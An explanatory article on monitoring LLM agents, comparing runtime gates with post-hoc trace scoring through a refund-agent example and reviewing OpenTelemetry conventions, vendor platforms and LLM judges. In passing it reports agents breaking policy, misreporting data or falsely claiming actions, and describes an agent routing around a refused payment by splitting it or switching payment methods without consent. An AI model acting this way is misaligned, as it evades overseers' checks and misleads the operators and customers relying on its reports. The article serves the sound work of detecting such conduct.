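# Evaluation platforms for LLM agents: scoring runs after the fact alongside runtime enforcement

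## Agent runs and the two moments at which they can be checked

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that acts through software tools, such as a shell, a database or a payment system. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and change business records, so a model's mistake can now cost somebody money. An operator can check an agent's conduct at two moments. In runtime enforcement, software inspects each action just before it runs, when it can still be refused. In post-hoc scoring, the operator stores a record of the work and assesses it afterward. Evaluation and observability platforms mostly do post-hoc scoring. In December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) put both into one product, as *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls* describes.

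### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, which also use a language model, by how the next step is chosen. In a workflow, programmers fix the sequence of steps in code, and the model works within those steps. In an agent, the model chooses each step based on the previous step's result, so nobody can know beforehand which steps the agent will take or how many.

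An agent runs in a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from the instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. If the model outputs a message for the user, the turn ends. Otherwise it outputs a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as the shell tool with a command to list a folder. The harness executes the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. An agent can repeat this loop hundreds of times before it produces a message.

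The model only produces text in an agreed format, and ordinary software carries out the action it describes, such as deleting a file or transferring money. Runtime enforcement happens between these two steps, when a component called a gate receives the proposed call and allows it, refuses it or holds it for a person to decide. The gate can only act on calls that pass through it. In Codex, for example, Bolin notes that the sandbox restricting file and network access covers the built-in shell tool, but tools from outside servers must provide their own guardrails.

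### A refund agent with four rules

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that handles refunds. It has tools for checking a customer's identity, opening an order, asking a manager for approval, paying a refund and sending email. It works under four rules:

1. No refund above $200 without a manager's approval.
2. Verify the customer's identity before opening an order.
3. Every refund must be followed by a confirmation email.
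4. Customers in like cases must be treated alike.

These rules are the agent's policy, and an action or pattern of actions that breaks one of them is a violation. The tools might not enforce any of the rules. For example, a payment system with no limit of its own will pay out $900 if the call is well formed. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark built on simulated business systems, also distinguishes between whether an operation is technically callable and whether it is appropriate under the policy.

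*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark with retail and airline versions, gives the agent a written policy, a simulated customer and databases it can reach only through tools. When the conversation ends, the benchmark computes a reward from the state of the database and the agent's messages.

A run is one agent's work on one task, from the request to the last action or reply. In the run below, a customer writes that her $260 espresso machine arrived cracked. She gives her email address, postcode and order number, and asks for her money back.

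| Step | The model's output | What a gate could test first | What the record keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call: compare email and postcode with the account | Does this agent have permission to use the tool? | The details and the result, a match |
| 2 | Call: open the order | Has an identity check succeeded in this run? | The item, its price and the delivery date |
| 3 | Call: ask a manager to approve $260 | Does the amount match the order? | The request, the manager's yes and the wait |
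| 4 | Call: refund $260 | Is the amount above $200 and, if so, is there an approval? | The amount and the payment reference |
| 5 | Call: send the confirmation email | Does the address belong to the verified customer? | The text and the delivery status |
| 6 | Final reply to the customer | Does the reply expose anyone's private data? | The reply |

For each model call and each tool call, the harness adds an entry called a span to the record. OpenTelemetry, an open-source framework for such records, defines a span as a unit of work or operation. Each span has a name and a duration, and spans nest into a tree. When one operation sets off another, the second becomes a child of the first, as Grafana Labs' *What is a span?* explains. This run has twelve spans, with six for model calls, five for tool calls and one parent span for the whole run.

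The tree of twelve spans is the trace, the stored record of the run. The *Evals FAQ* on hamel.dev, a guide for teams that build on language models, warns that vendors define "trace" and "span" differently. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms.

After step 6, a scorer can evaluate the trace. A scorer is any procedure that turns a trace into a score or a label. It can be code, a person or a second language model, which is then called an LLM judge. Some scorers go beyond the trace and check what the run left behind, which is called an end-state check. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends with the words "Your flight has been booked", and the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For the refund agent, an end-state check would look for $260 in the payments table, whatever the agent claimed in its reply at step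 6.

### What a gate and a scorer have to go on

At step 4 the gate has the proposed amount, the order and the run so far. It cannot check whether the confirmation email will follow, because the model has not produced that call yet. hamel.dev's *What's the difference between guardrails & evaluators?* gives the usual time limit for an inline check like this one as a few milliseconds, which favours pattern matching, type checks and small classifiers.

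The sample policy for AWS's product is a typical rule of this kind. It allows a refund call only if the user has the refund agent role and the amount is below $200. Rule 1 could take nearly the same form, but it would need "at most" instead of "below" and a way to look up approvals.

A gate can refuse an acceptable action, such as a valid refund for which the manager's approval at step 3 went to the wrong system. The share of acceptable actions it refuses is its false block rate. It can also let a violation through, such as an unapproved $260 refund, and the share of violations it fails to catch is its miss rate. Customers notice false blocks at once, and hamel.dev reports that teams treat them as production bugs. Teams can guard against them by first running the gate in log-only mode, which records the actions it would have refused but lets them through. AWS offers this mode for testing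 a policy before enforcing it.

A scorer can use the email, the reply, the manager's answer and, if the operator wants, last month's ten thousand other runs for comparison, without which rule 4 can't be interpreted. It can also take minutes and use a large model, but by the time it runs, the $260 has gone. The first drawback Anthropic lists for monitoring an agent in live use is that problems reach users before the team hears of them. A gate can therefore refuse a proposed violation so that it remains an attempt, while a scorer that reads live runs mostly finds completed violations, along with any attempts the gate has logged.

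Scoring after a run and enforcement during it differ more in when they happen than in how they work, and the same code could do either job. According to hamel.dev's *Can my evaluators also be used to automatically fix or correct outputs*, whether a scorer can also serve as a gate depends on its speed, cost and error rate. An LLM judge that takes eight seconds and errs once in twenty cases may be useful for a weekly report but too slow and unreliable to check every refund before it is issued.

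A refusal does not end the run either. It normally goes back into the loop as the result of the call, and the model produces something else. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes an example from an airline run by the model Kimi-K2-Thinking. The customer had asked for a refund to a travel certificate, and the booking tool returned an error because certificates were not valid for that purpose. The agent's next call used the customer's gift card instead, without the fresh consent that the policy required. This refusal came from a tool, but the model is in much the same position after a refusal from a gate.

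*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, adds a third moment, when a complete plan can be checked before any of it runs. This was the most common approach in the sample, with 15 studies, compared with 8 that checked at runtime and 6 that checked after the run. Most of those 15 need a finite workflow defined in advance. An agent that chooses each step only after seeing the previous result has no complete plan to check, so in practice it can only be checked during or after the run.

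A monitor that follows the run as it unfolds and can pause it falls between these two cases. Suppose the refund agent is refused a $260 payment and then tries to pay $130 twice. A gate that tests one amount at a time passes both calls. A monitor that keeps a running total can stop the run before the second payment, though it can't undo the first. A gate that remembers earlier calls could do this too, so the boundary between gates and monitors is blurry. Other monitors estimate from the steps so far how likely a later violation is, and warn early; Dantas and colleagues found only one study of that type. They also point out that papers use "runtime monitoring" both for systems that intervene and for systems that only report, so a product described this way may not be able to stop a run.

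OpenAI checks its own Codex runs at both moments. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a sandbox, with an approval step for actions that would cross its boundary. A second model can approve low-risk requests by itself. OpenAI considers this control "only half the job", so Codex also logs prompts, approval decisions and tool results, whereas an ordinary security log would show that a file changed but seldom why. When a security alert goes off, another agent reads the Codex logs to work out what the user had asked for and passes its analysis to human staff.

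The discussion so far concerns live runs, and scoring them is called online evaluation. In offline evaluation, teams score runs on a fixed set of test tasks, usually before release. Finding a mistake only after one of these runs does no harm, because the customers and money are simulated. Offline evaluation can reveal a regression, which is a drop in quality or compliance after a change to the model, prompt, tools or policy. For example, if a new prompt makes the agent skip identity checks on the test tasks, the team can keep that version away from real orders.

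### Quality and compliance

A score can measure a run's quality or its compliance. Quality is how well the agent did the task, including whether it got the amount right, replied clearly and avoided needless delay. Compliance is whether it kept the rules. In the espresso machine example, suppose the agent skips step 3 and pays the $260 directly. The customer gets the correct sum within a minute, with a friendly message and a confirmation email. This run is better than the original on quality, but it violates rule 1. If the agent instead keeps every rule but asks for the order number four times and ignores the customer's question about a replacement, the run is compliant but its quality is poor.

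Cao and colleagues measured how often the first combination occurs. They ran three models on τ-bench, four times per task, and took the benchmark's own verdict on whether each run had succeeded. An LLM judge then examined every transcript for six faults: breaking the policy, misstating it, claiming actions that never happened (or hiding ones that did), misreporting data, disregarding the customer's wishes and leaving questions unanswered. A success with any of these faults they call a corrupt success. The retail results were:

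| Model | Success rate | Success rate without faults | Tasks passed in all four runs | Passed in all four without faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |

Mistral-Large-3 has a higher success rate than Kimi-K2-Thinking but falls behind it when faults are counted. Across the retail and airline tasks, 27% to 78% of a model's successes were corrupt.

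Only the first of the six faults behind those percentages is an action that breaks policy, which is what a refund gate would try to stop. Counting only that fault, the three models did better, with compliant actions in 91%, 73% and 50% of retail runs. GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own. The researchers read all 131 flagged successes from the airline tasks and agreed with about 94% to 95% of the flags, so false alarms cannot explain much of the gap between success and compliance, but checking only flagged runs does not show what the judge missed. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may break fewer rules. It still seems safe to conclude that a run can succeed without complying, though the size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as a fault.

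One of the airline cases shows how a run can pass an end-state check and still do damage. A customer claimed Gold membership and demanded compensation. The agent looked up her profile, which listed her as "regular", then passed her to a human colleague with a summary describing her as a Gold member. The run earned full marks because the database had not changed, as the test required, but the colleague would have received a false statement that looked verified.

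Success scoring can also fail an agent that acted correctly. In another case from Cao and colleagues, the agent correctly refused a series of improper changes to a booking and offered the customer a new flight that the policy allowed. The test's author had not foreseen a new booking, so the test would have failed the run if the agent had made one. The run passed only because the simulated customer accepted the offer and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could make the booking.

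Anthropic advises grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents often find valid routes that the test's author did not expect. This is sensible for judging quality but not enough for judging compliance, since rule 2 is about the path. An identity check made after the order is open comes too late, even if the final state of the database is identical. Anthropic's own sample test for a refund agent requires particular calls, including an identity check and a confirmation message, alongside a rubric for empathy and a check that the refund went through.

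Required calls matter because many violations are omissions. *MANTRA* (2026), a method for generating compliance tests, ran six models on 285 tasks, five times each. None reached very high compliance, and 76% of the 10,895 failed checks were due to a missing call. For example, if the refund agent never tries to send the confirmation email, a gate has no proposed action to refuse.

Dantas and colleagues combine the two questions in a single figure, the safe success rate, which is the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking the safety rule in question. An operator using this rate would give no credit for the unapproved $260 or to an agent that stays within the rules by refunding nobody. A compliance score alone would rate that second agent as perfect on rules 1 to 3. But a team cannot tell from a fall in the combined rate whether its agent has started to break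 rules or has become worse at refunds. These problems have different remedies, so the separate scores are still worth keeping.

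## What evaluation platforms record and score

Most teams that build agents record what the agents do, but far fewer score it. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, surveyed more than 1,300 professionals in late 2025 for its *State of Agent Engineering*. Of these, 89% had some form of observability for their agents, 52% ran offline evaluations and 37% ran online ones. LangChain sells LangSmith, a platform for all three, so it benefits if companies think they are behind on these practices. People who answer a LangChain survey probably use such tools more than most, which would make all three figures too high for companies in general. The gap between recording and scoring is more believable, because a team can often start recording with a few lines of code but has to decide what a good run is before it can score anything.

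### How a run becomes a trace

Instrumentation is the code that creates the spans, which a platform such as LangSmith, Langfuse, Braintrust, Datadog or Grafana assembles into a trace. Some agent frameworks include this code, and for others engineers have to write it. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes how engineers find where to attach their code in the framework, translate the framework's operations into standard names, test the result, and repair it when the framework changes. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the finished code.

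A company can also record at a gateway, a server that forwards requests from its agents to the model providers. Wang (2026) notes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that a gateway records models, token counts and delays for every team at once, but misses anything that doesn't pass through it, such as a tool that runs inside the agent's own program. Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway, so the admission has some added credibility.

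OpenTelemetry has published standard names for the spans and fields. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the name of a model-call span consists of the operation and the model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the parent span for the whole run. Here are five of the twelve spans from the espresso machine refund, with invented values:

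| Span | Duration | Usual fields | Content, if the shop opts in |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent refund-agent` | 20 min 31 s | `gen_ai.agent.version`: 2026-09-14; `gen_ai.conversation.id`: conv_8841 | The system instructions, with the four rules |
| `chat model-x` | 3 s | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`: 2,600; `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens`: 70 | The messages so far and the proposed request for approval |
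| `execute_tool request_approval` | 20 min | `gen_ai.operation.name`: execute_tool; no error | The amount, $260, and the manager's yes |
| `chat model-x` | 4 s | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`: 2,800; `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens`: 80 | The proposed refund of $260 |
| `execute_tool pay_refund` | 1 s | `gen_ai.operation.name`: execute_tool; no error | The order number, the amount and the payment reference |

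The last column determines what anyone can check later. OpenTelemetry makes message content opt-in and warns that it probably contains personal data. If the shop leaves it off, the trace still shows that the approval tool ran before the refund tool, but not the refund amount or the manager's answer. Nobody can then check rule 1, which requires approval above $200. A scorer can check only part of rule 2, because the trace shows that the identity check came before the order was opened but not whether the check succeeded. A team that records only the usual fields may therefore be unable to tell a compliant refund from a violation, even with a complete set of traces.

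The conversation identifier groups runs into a session. If the customer writes again the next day to ask for a replacement, the agent starts a second run with its own trace, and the shared identifier links the two. According to OpenTelemetry, instrumentation should fill in this field when the identifier is readily available. Otherwise, the shop's developers may have to add it. Without it, two $130 refunds for the same machine, paid in separate runs, would look unrelated.

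OpenAI, for example, can export five types of Codex event through OpenTelemetry: user prompts, decisions on whether to approve tool calls, tool results, MCP server use, and the network proxy's decisions to allow or deny connections. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools.) Prompts have their own setting, which OpenAI's sample configuration turns on.

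The log of network decisions is useful because a denied connection changes nothing in the outside world, so the log might hold the only lasting evidence of the attempt. For example, OpenAI's sample policy would block Codex from posting source code to pastebin.com, a public text-sharing site. OpenAI also counts how often the sandbox blocks Codex or asks for permission, which helps it find rules that need adjusting.

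### An unfinished standard

OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions for generative AI, which name and define these fields, are not yet stable. The project first kept them alongside its general conventions and revised them in nearly every release. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the changes: version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, 1.38 added an event for evaluation results, 1.39 added conventions for MCP, 1.40 added counts for cached tokens, and 1.41 added counts for reasoning tokens.

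According to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the project moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, with version 1.42.0 of the general conventions, and no longer maintains the old pages. Wang checked the new repository on August 21, 2026 and found the conventions still marked "Development", with no official release. In May, Greptime had found no public timeline for making them stable.

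An unstable standard can cause errors that are hard to notice. OpenTelemetry tells the makers of existing instrumentation to keep their current attribute names by default and offer the newer ones as an option. A company with two agents may therefore have one that records its provider under `gen_ai.system` and another that uses `gen_ai.provider.name`. A dashboard that filters on the newer name will leave out the first agent without showing an error.

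Platforms reduce the problem by translating the data they receive, as Datadog does when it maps OpenTelemetry fields to its own format. But vendors differ in the names they recommend. Sentry's *AI agent observability*, a guide from a company that sells error monitoring, labels each model call `gen_ai.request`, where OpenTelemetry would use an operation such as `chat`. A talk at Observability Summit North America (2026) described adoption of the conventions as uneven.

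Wang advises adopting the standard but fixing the version in use and testing which fields arrive. This matters more for compliance than for debugging. An engineer who sees an empty dashboard column will look for the cause, but an automatic check that still uses a renamed field's old name may find no violations for months.

### What a trace leaves out

A trace records what a tool returned, which can differ from what happened in the outside world. If the payment service returns "accepted" and the bank rejects the transfer the next morning, the trace of the refund run will still show a successful payment. Conversely, if the payment service emails customers automatically, a scorer that looks for a call to the email tool will report a violation of rule 3 even though the rule was kept.

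Traces also miss work done outside the instrumented code. When a coding agent writes and runs a script, the trace may contain only one span for the shell command, even if the script contacted fifty websites. Recording at the operating-system level can capture some of this work. OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0.0 of a tool that captures traces from running Linux applications without changes to their source code. It reports request rates, errors, delays and which services depend on each other. This data could reveal an unexpected connection to the payment service, but an operator would still need the agent's own trace to learn which customer request led to it.

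Teams also remove content on purpose. OpenTelemetry allows instrumentation to filter or shorten messages, and TrueFoundry's gateway has an option that strips its own input and output fields from exported traces while keeping token counts and delays. If the shop deletes every email address to protect its customers, a scorer can't check whether the confirmation went to the right person. Replacing each address with a consistent code would preserve that check, which only requires matching one address against another.

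Some runs are missing because storing every trace is expensive, so companies keep a sample. A system that decides at the start of a run whether to keep it has little information. OpenTelemetry lists five fields that should be available then because they can matter for sampling: the operation, the provider, the model, and the server's address and port. None of them shows whether the run will end in a $260 refund. To keep the trace of every large refund, the shop has to wait until the run is over before deciding.

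Wang notes that even a complete trace does not contain the model's private reasoning. A reader can see that the agent called the refund tool after the manager said no, but can only guess why.

These gaps are most dangerous when a scorer passes runs because evidence is missing. Grafana's *Set up and monitor online evaluation* describes a template that checks for excessive use of patient data under HIPAA, the American health privacy law. The template fails a run only when the excess is clear, and passes it when the recorded data can't establish how much data the agent needed. Grafana presents the template as a cautious signal for human reviewers, and the choice is reasonable for that purpose. However, switching off content capture could raise the pass rate. A third result, "could not be assessed", would separate runs that lack evidence from runs that pass on the evidence.

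### How long to keep traces

The right retention period depends on how late a problem can surface. A customer may dispute a refund weeks after the run, and a security team may want to know whether an attack discovered today also worked last spring. Keeping records longer takes more storage and leaves more personal data for someone to steal. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Parsing the Stream*, studied twelve real agent sessions totaling 112 megabytes, or about 9 megabytes each. They chose the sessions partly for their size, and the refund run would be far smaller. But a company with a thousand sessions of that size a day would collect about 1.7 terabytes in six months.

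Wang recommends settling several questions before turning on content capture, including where the data may go, who can retrieve it and how long it is kept. One sensible option is to delete message content early and keep the usual fields longer, but a company then can't check old runs for violations like the unapproved refund. Another is to extract the facts the rules depend on, such as the amount and the approval, and keep those after deleting the conversation.

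A company that expects to use traces as evidence also needs to show that nobody has altered them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's system stores a cryptographic fingerprint with each message, tool call and tool result. If someone later changes the text, it will no longer match its fingerprint, so the change can be detected even where the main record contains only an excerpt.

The EU AI Act will make logging mandatory for some companies. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the providers and users of these systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. High-risk systems include those that select job applicants or assess people's credit, but a refund agent would probably not qualify. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into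 force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review, postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Grafana already offers four templates for scoring traces with the Act in mind, but states that they are not a finding of compliance. The templates can't establish, for example, whether a human reviewed a decision.

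### Six ways to score the refund

The shop can now score the espresso machine run. The table shows what six types of scorer would read and what each might return, again with invented results.

| Scorer | What it reads | Result for this run |
|---|---|---|
| Operational counts | Durations, token counts and errors | 20 min 31 s; 16,600 tokens; about 6 cents; no errors or repeated calls |
| Code check | Tool names, their order and their arguments | Pass on rules 1, 2 and 3 |
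| End-state check | The payments table and the mail server | One payment of $260 and one delivered email |
| LLM judge | A transcript and written criteria | 5 out of 5 for clarity |
| User feedback | The customer's rating or later behaviour | Four stars, with the comment "slow" |
| Human annotation | The trace and any other records the reviewer opens | "Correct, but find out why approval took so long" |

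None of these can assess rule 4, on equal treatment, because each covers only one run or session. Grafana also leaves unequal effects across groups to separate analysis.

#### Operational counts

Operational counts are easy to collect, and ordinary monitoring software has produced them for decades. On their own, they can make a bad run look healthy. Sentry describes a request that returned a success code after 4.2 seconds, even though the agent had chosen the wrong tool during its third model call and accurately summarised the outdated information it received. Counts can also make a working agent look faulty. The refund run took twenty minutes because the agent was waiting for the manager.

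Token totals can be too high when the same tokens are counted more than once. In the coding sessions that Pakhomov and Nijkamp studied, the log split each message from the model into several records, such as one for its text and one for each tool call, and repeated the message's full token count on every record. Adding up these counts inflated the total by roughly 2 to 3.5 times across the sessions, and by as much as 3.49 times in one session. A similar mistake is possible with OpenTelemetry's fields, because both the span for the whole run and the spans for its model calls can have token counts. A change in logging could therefore set off a cost alert.

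Loop detection usually means counting repeated or unusually frequent calls. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested a set of rule-based detectors on 30 synthetic traces with 48 planted faults. The detectors found every fault and raised no false alarms. On real work, however, the rule for too many tool calls also flagged runs that needed many calls. A limit of, say, fifteen calls might work well for a refund agent, which has a narrow job, but a coding agent's workload varies too much for a single limit.

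#### Code checks

A code check applies a fixed test and always returns the same answer for the same trace. Grafana offers checks for text patterns, data structure, and simple properties such as length. For rule 1, the shop could write code that finds every refund above $200 and looks for an earlier approval. The code has to check that the manager said yes and that the order number and amount match. If it only looks for a call to the approval tool, it will pass a run in which the manager said no or approved a different order.

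The order of tool calls is just as easy to check incorrectly. AWS's AgentCore Evaluations can compare an agent's tool calls with an expected list. *I tried the batch evaluation (Preview) of AgentCore Evaluations*, by the Japanese IT company Classmethod, describes one version that requires the listed tools in the right order but allows others in between. Another accepts any order as long as all the listed tools appear, so it would pass an agent that opened the customer's order before verifying the customer, which rule 2 forbids. Classmethod also found that these comparisons work for batches of runs and for runs a developer submits, but not in online evaluation. A shop on AgentCore would need another method to check rule 2 on live runs.

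Code checks are weakest where violations have no fixed form. Grafana's templates for leaked passwords and access keys recognise known formats. Grafana left out a general search for random-looking text because it produced too many false positives, and says the templates can't detect every secret. Teams that use such checks face the same choice between false positives and missed secrets.

#### End-state checks

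An end-state check can catch the payment that the bank rejected. For a live agent, the scorer needs permission to read the payments table, which the evaluation platform often can't access. The shop can run the check on its own servers and send the result to the platform. Grafana accepts outside scores like this, each with the identifier of the response it belongs to, the scorer's name and version, a value, a pass or fail, and an explanation. OpenTelemetry's event for evaluation results has fields for a score, a label and an explanation. Wang stresses that OpenTelemetry only stores the result and does no judging.

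The usual difficulty is timing. A check one second after the run may find a payment that fails the next day, while waiting until then may turn up a second refund that a human colleague made in the meantime. Neither happens in offline evaluation, because only one run uses the test database. In live use, the check should look up the payment reference from the trace instead of searching for any $260 payment.

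#### LLM judges

Teams use an LLM judge for questions that code can't answer, such as whether the reply was clear. The judge receives written criteria and part of the trace. Grafana requests a structured answer from the judge's provider and checks that the score is within the allowed range. It then determines pass or fail using a threshold that the team has set and the judge cannot change.

A judge can find only the violations that show up in the part of the trace it receives. A judge scoring a single span might read only the final reply, and "Your refund of $260 is on its way" would earn full marks for clarity whether or not the manager had approved the refund. A judge scoring the whole run can compare the reply with the tool calls. For run-level judges, Grafana provides a compact transcript and a detailed one that includes tool arguments and results. One of its templates for these judges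 fails an agent for claiming an outcome that the tool results contradict, and another fails an agent for taking an important outside action without apparent permission from the user.

A judge that scores a whole session can detect that the agent asked for the same order number on Monday and again on Tuesday, but a long session may not fit into a single request. Pakhomov and Nijkamp asked language models factual questions about the twelve coding sessions, such as which files the agent had changed. One model, Sonnet 5, got 48% right when it read the last 100,000 characters of each raw record and 87% when it read a short summary that a program had compiled from the whole record. Reading the raw excerpts cost $2.37 for the twelve sessions, and reading the summaries cost $0.42. The researchers designed the questions and the summary together, which favours the summary, so the cost saving is more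 certain than the size of the accuracy gain. The result still suggests that a team should choose what a judge reads as carefully as it chooses the criteria. For example, no judge could detect the unapproved refund from a summary that had no field for approvals.

#### Customers and human reviewers

Langfuse's *What is LLM Observability and LLM Monitoring?* counts ratings and comments as explicit user feedback, and retries or accepted suggestions as implicit feedback. Langfuse links both to the trace, so a developer can start from a bad rating and read what happened. Many customers leave no rating. Feedback also reflects what customers wanted, so it is a poor measure of compliance. A customer may well give five stars after receiving $900 without approval, and may give one star after the agent correctly refuses a request.

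A human reviewer can interpret unusual cases and look up records that the trace lacks, but human review is slow and expensive, and reviewers disagree. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite research in which a shared list of failure types helped reviewers reach a kappa of 0.88. For the refund agent, a reviewer who has the four rules will probably label runs more consistently than one who has to decide whether each run was "good". She will also need the full content, because she can't tell whether an approval is missing if the trace never records approvals.

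### How teams set up online evaluation

To score live runs, a team decides which traffic to score, how much of it to sample, which scorers to use, and what to do when scores fall. The details below come from the vendors' documentation, which describes what the products offer but not how well they work.

AWS made AgentCore Evaluations generally available on March 31, 2026, with 13 built-in evaluators (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available*, 2026). One mode samples and scores live traces, and another lets developers submit runs for testing, such as before releasing a change. A configuration for live traffic can include up to ten evaluators and five filters, and it scores 10% of sessions by default (AWS, *Create online evaluation*).

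The shop's configuration might look like this:

| Question | Scorer | Traffic | Share scored | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did a manager approve every refund above $200? | Code | Runs that called the refund tool | 100% | Any failure |
| Did the confirmation email go out? | End-state check | Runs that paid a refund | 100% | Any failure |
| Was the reply clear? | LLM judge | All runs | 10% | Pass rate below 90% |

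The first two scorers cost almost nothing per run, so the shop has no reason to sample. The judge costs more. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test, the price was about 20 cents per long session, so judging 10,000 such sessions a day would cost about $2,000. Grafana lets teams reduce this cost by running a code check first and calling the judge only if the run meets a condition. A default sampling rate of 10% is suitable for measuring average clarity, but it leaves nine out of ten sessions unexamined when a team is looking for rare violations.

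Sampling rates are easy to misread because products use different units. In AWS's sample code for Python, a rate of 1.0 means 1% of interactions. Pydantic, which makes tools for Python programmers, writes 1% as 0.01 and uses 1.0 to mean every call. A developer who copies a rate between them will score 100 times more or fewer interactions than intended.

Teams with several scorers also have to decide whether the samples should overlap. By default, Pydantic samples calls independently for each scorer. If one scorer runs on 10% of calls and another on 1%, both will score the same call only once in a thousand. In Pydantic's other mode, the first scorer also scores every call the second one does, so a team can see where the two disagree. Pydantic also limits how many evaluations run at once, and by default it drops any above the limit without a warning. Those losses would fall mostly at busy times,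 when the agent may behave differently, so a team should at least record them.

To score a whole session, the platform has to infer when the session has ended. AWS uses an idle timeout, which defaults to 15 minutes and can be set from 1 to 60. In the refund run, the manager took 20 minutes to approve the refund. With the default timeout, the platform could treat the session as finished before the agent had paid the refund, and a judge might then report that the agent never solved the customer's problem. The shop should set the timeout above its longest normal wait for approval.

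The products also handle changes to scorers differently. AWS locks a custom evaluator while a live evaluation is using it, so a team must copy it to change the criteria. Grafana lets teams edit an evaluation's settings and keeps a history of the last ten edits, with the editor's name and a comparison of the two versions. Locking keeps scores comparable over time, because a fall in the score can't come from a change in the criteria. An editable scorer is more convenient while a team is still deciding what to measure. In either case, new criteria do not automatically apply to past traffic. Grafana scores only new traffic, so a rule that the shop adds in October will have no results for September.

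Langfuse and Grafana can both alert a team when too many runs fail. Since July 2026, Langfuse's alerts have covered true-or-false scores, such as whether a run failed a policy check. Grafana's documentation gives an example alert that fires when fewer than 90% of evaluations pass. That threshold is reasonable for clarity but would be far too loose for rule 1. If 1,000 refunds needed approval in a day and the agent skipped it for 20 of them, 98% would pass and the alert would not fire.

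Grafana can also send failed conversations to a collection, where people label them or turn them into test cases. When an evaluation contains several scorers, this happens only if the conversation fails all of them. Suppose the shop puts the approval check and the clarity judge in the same evaluation. An agent that pays $260 without approval but writes a friendly reply will fail the first and pass the second, so its run will not reach the reviewers. The shop can avoid this by putting the approval check in its own evaluation.

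## How accurately language models judge agent runs

An operator can use an LLM judge to decide whether a run succeeded, whether it broke a rule, and which step caused a failure. These judgments usually get harder in that order. Success is often visible in the final result, but a broken rule may not be, and finding the cause of a failure requires separating the first mistake from its consequences. A judge's accuracy also depends on what it reads and on its instructions, sometimes more than on which model it is.

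### From trace to verdict

The judge's input has a size limit, so software first has to shorten the trace. Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, describe how LiteTrajEval, a system that Huawei uses on its own agents, does this. The longest trace in their tests had 360,899 characters, and the judge receives at most 50,000. The program works in four steps:

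1. It reduces the trace to the task, the final answer and an ordered list of steps.
2. It labels each step's output as ok, warning or error, using text patterns that a language model drew up beforehand from old traces.
3. It compresses tables and similar data, and replaces repeated text with a reference to where the text first appeared.
4. If the result is still too long, it shortens the longest outputs, starting with the steps labelled ok and leaving errors until last.

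In the refund run, this treatment would probably keep a manager's one-word "no" because it is short. It might drop an exception on page seven of the refund policy, since the policy is a long output from a step that looks fine.

The judge also needs a rubric, a list of criteria for its verdict. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) distinguishes three formats: pointwise judging, where the model scores one output at a time; pairwise judging, where it picks the better of two; and checklist judging, where it answers a series of narrower questions. A checklist suits compliance best. From a pairwise verdict, the shop would only learn which of two refund runs was better, and the agent may have skipped the approval in both.

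In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) gives the judge eight rules for a refund agent, such as "Confirm eligibility before moving any money". The judge must write out its reasoning before stating whether the run was faulty, which step went wrong first, what type of fault it was and how confident the judge is. This order lets the verdict build on the reasoning, although Mohammadi notes that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it decided.

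LiteTrajEval does all of this for a whole run in one model call. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) instead judges each step separately. Its judges receive only what the agent had seen up to that step, as does a model that reviews actions before they run. A judge that reads the finished run has an advantage, because a later step can reveal that an earlier one was wrong.

### Did the run succeed?

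The best recent judges come close to human reviewers at deciding whether an agent has completed part of a task, when they can see the evidence. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on agents that operate a computer through its screen. It divided 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, such as opening a file or changing a setting, and human annotators spent more than 5,000 hours labelling the agents' steps. The judge received the whole run in one request, which could include hundreds of screenshots. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the annotators 94.1% of the time on whether the agent had completed a subgoal. Independent human reviewers agreed with them 95.6% of the time.

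The same judge did much worse on two other questions about each step. The measure here is macro-F1, which averages accuracy over the "yes" and "no" answers so that the commoner answer doesn't dominate, and 100 is perfect:

| Question about a step | Human reviewer | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal was the agent working on? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Was that subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
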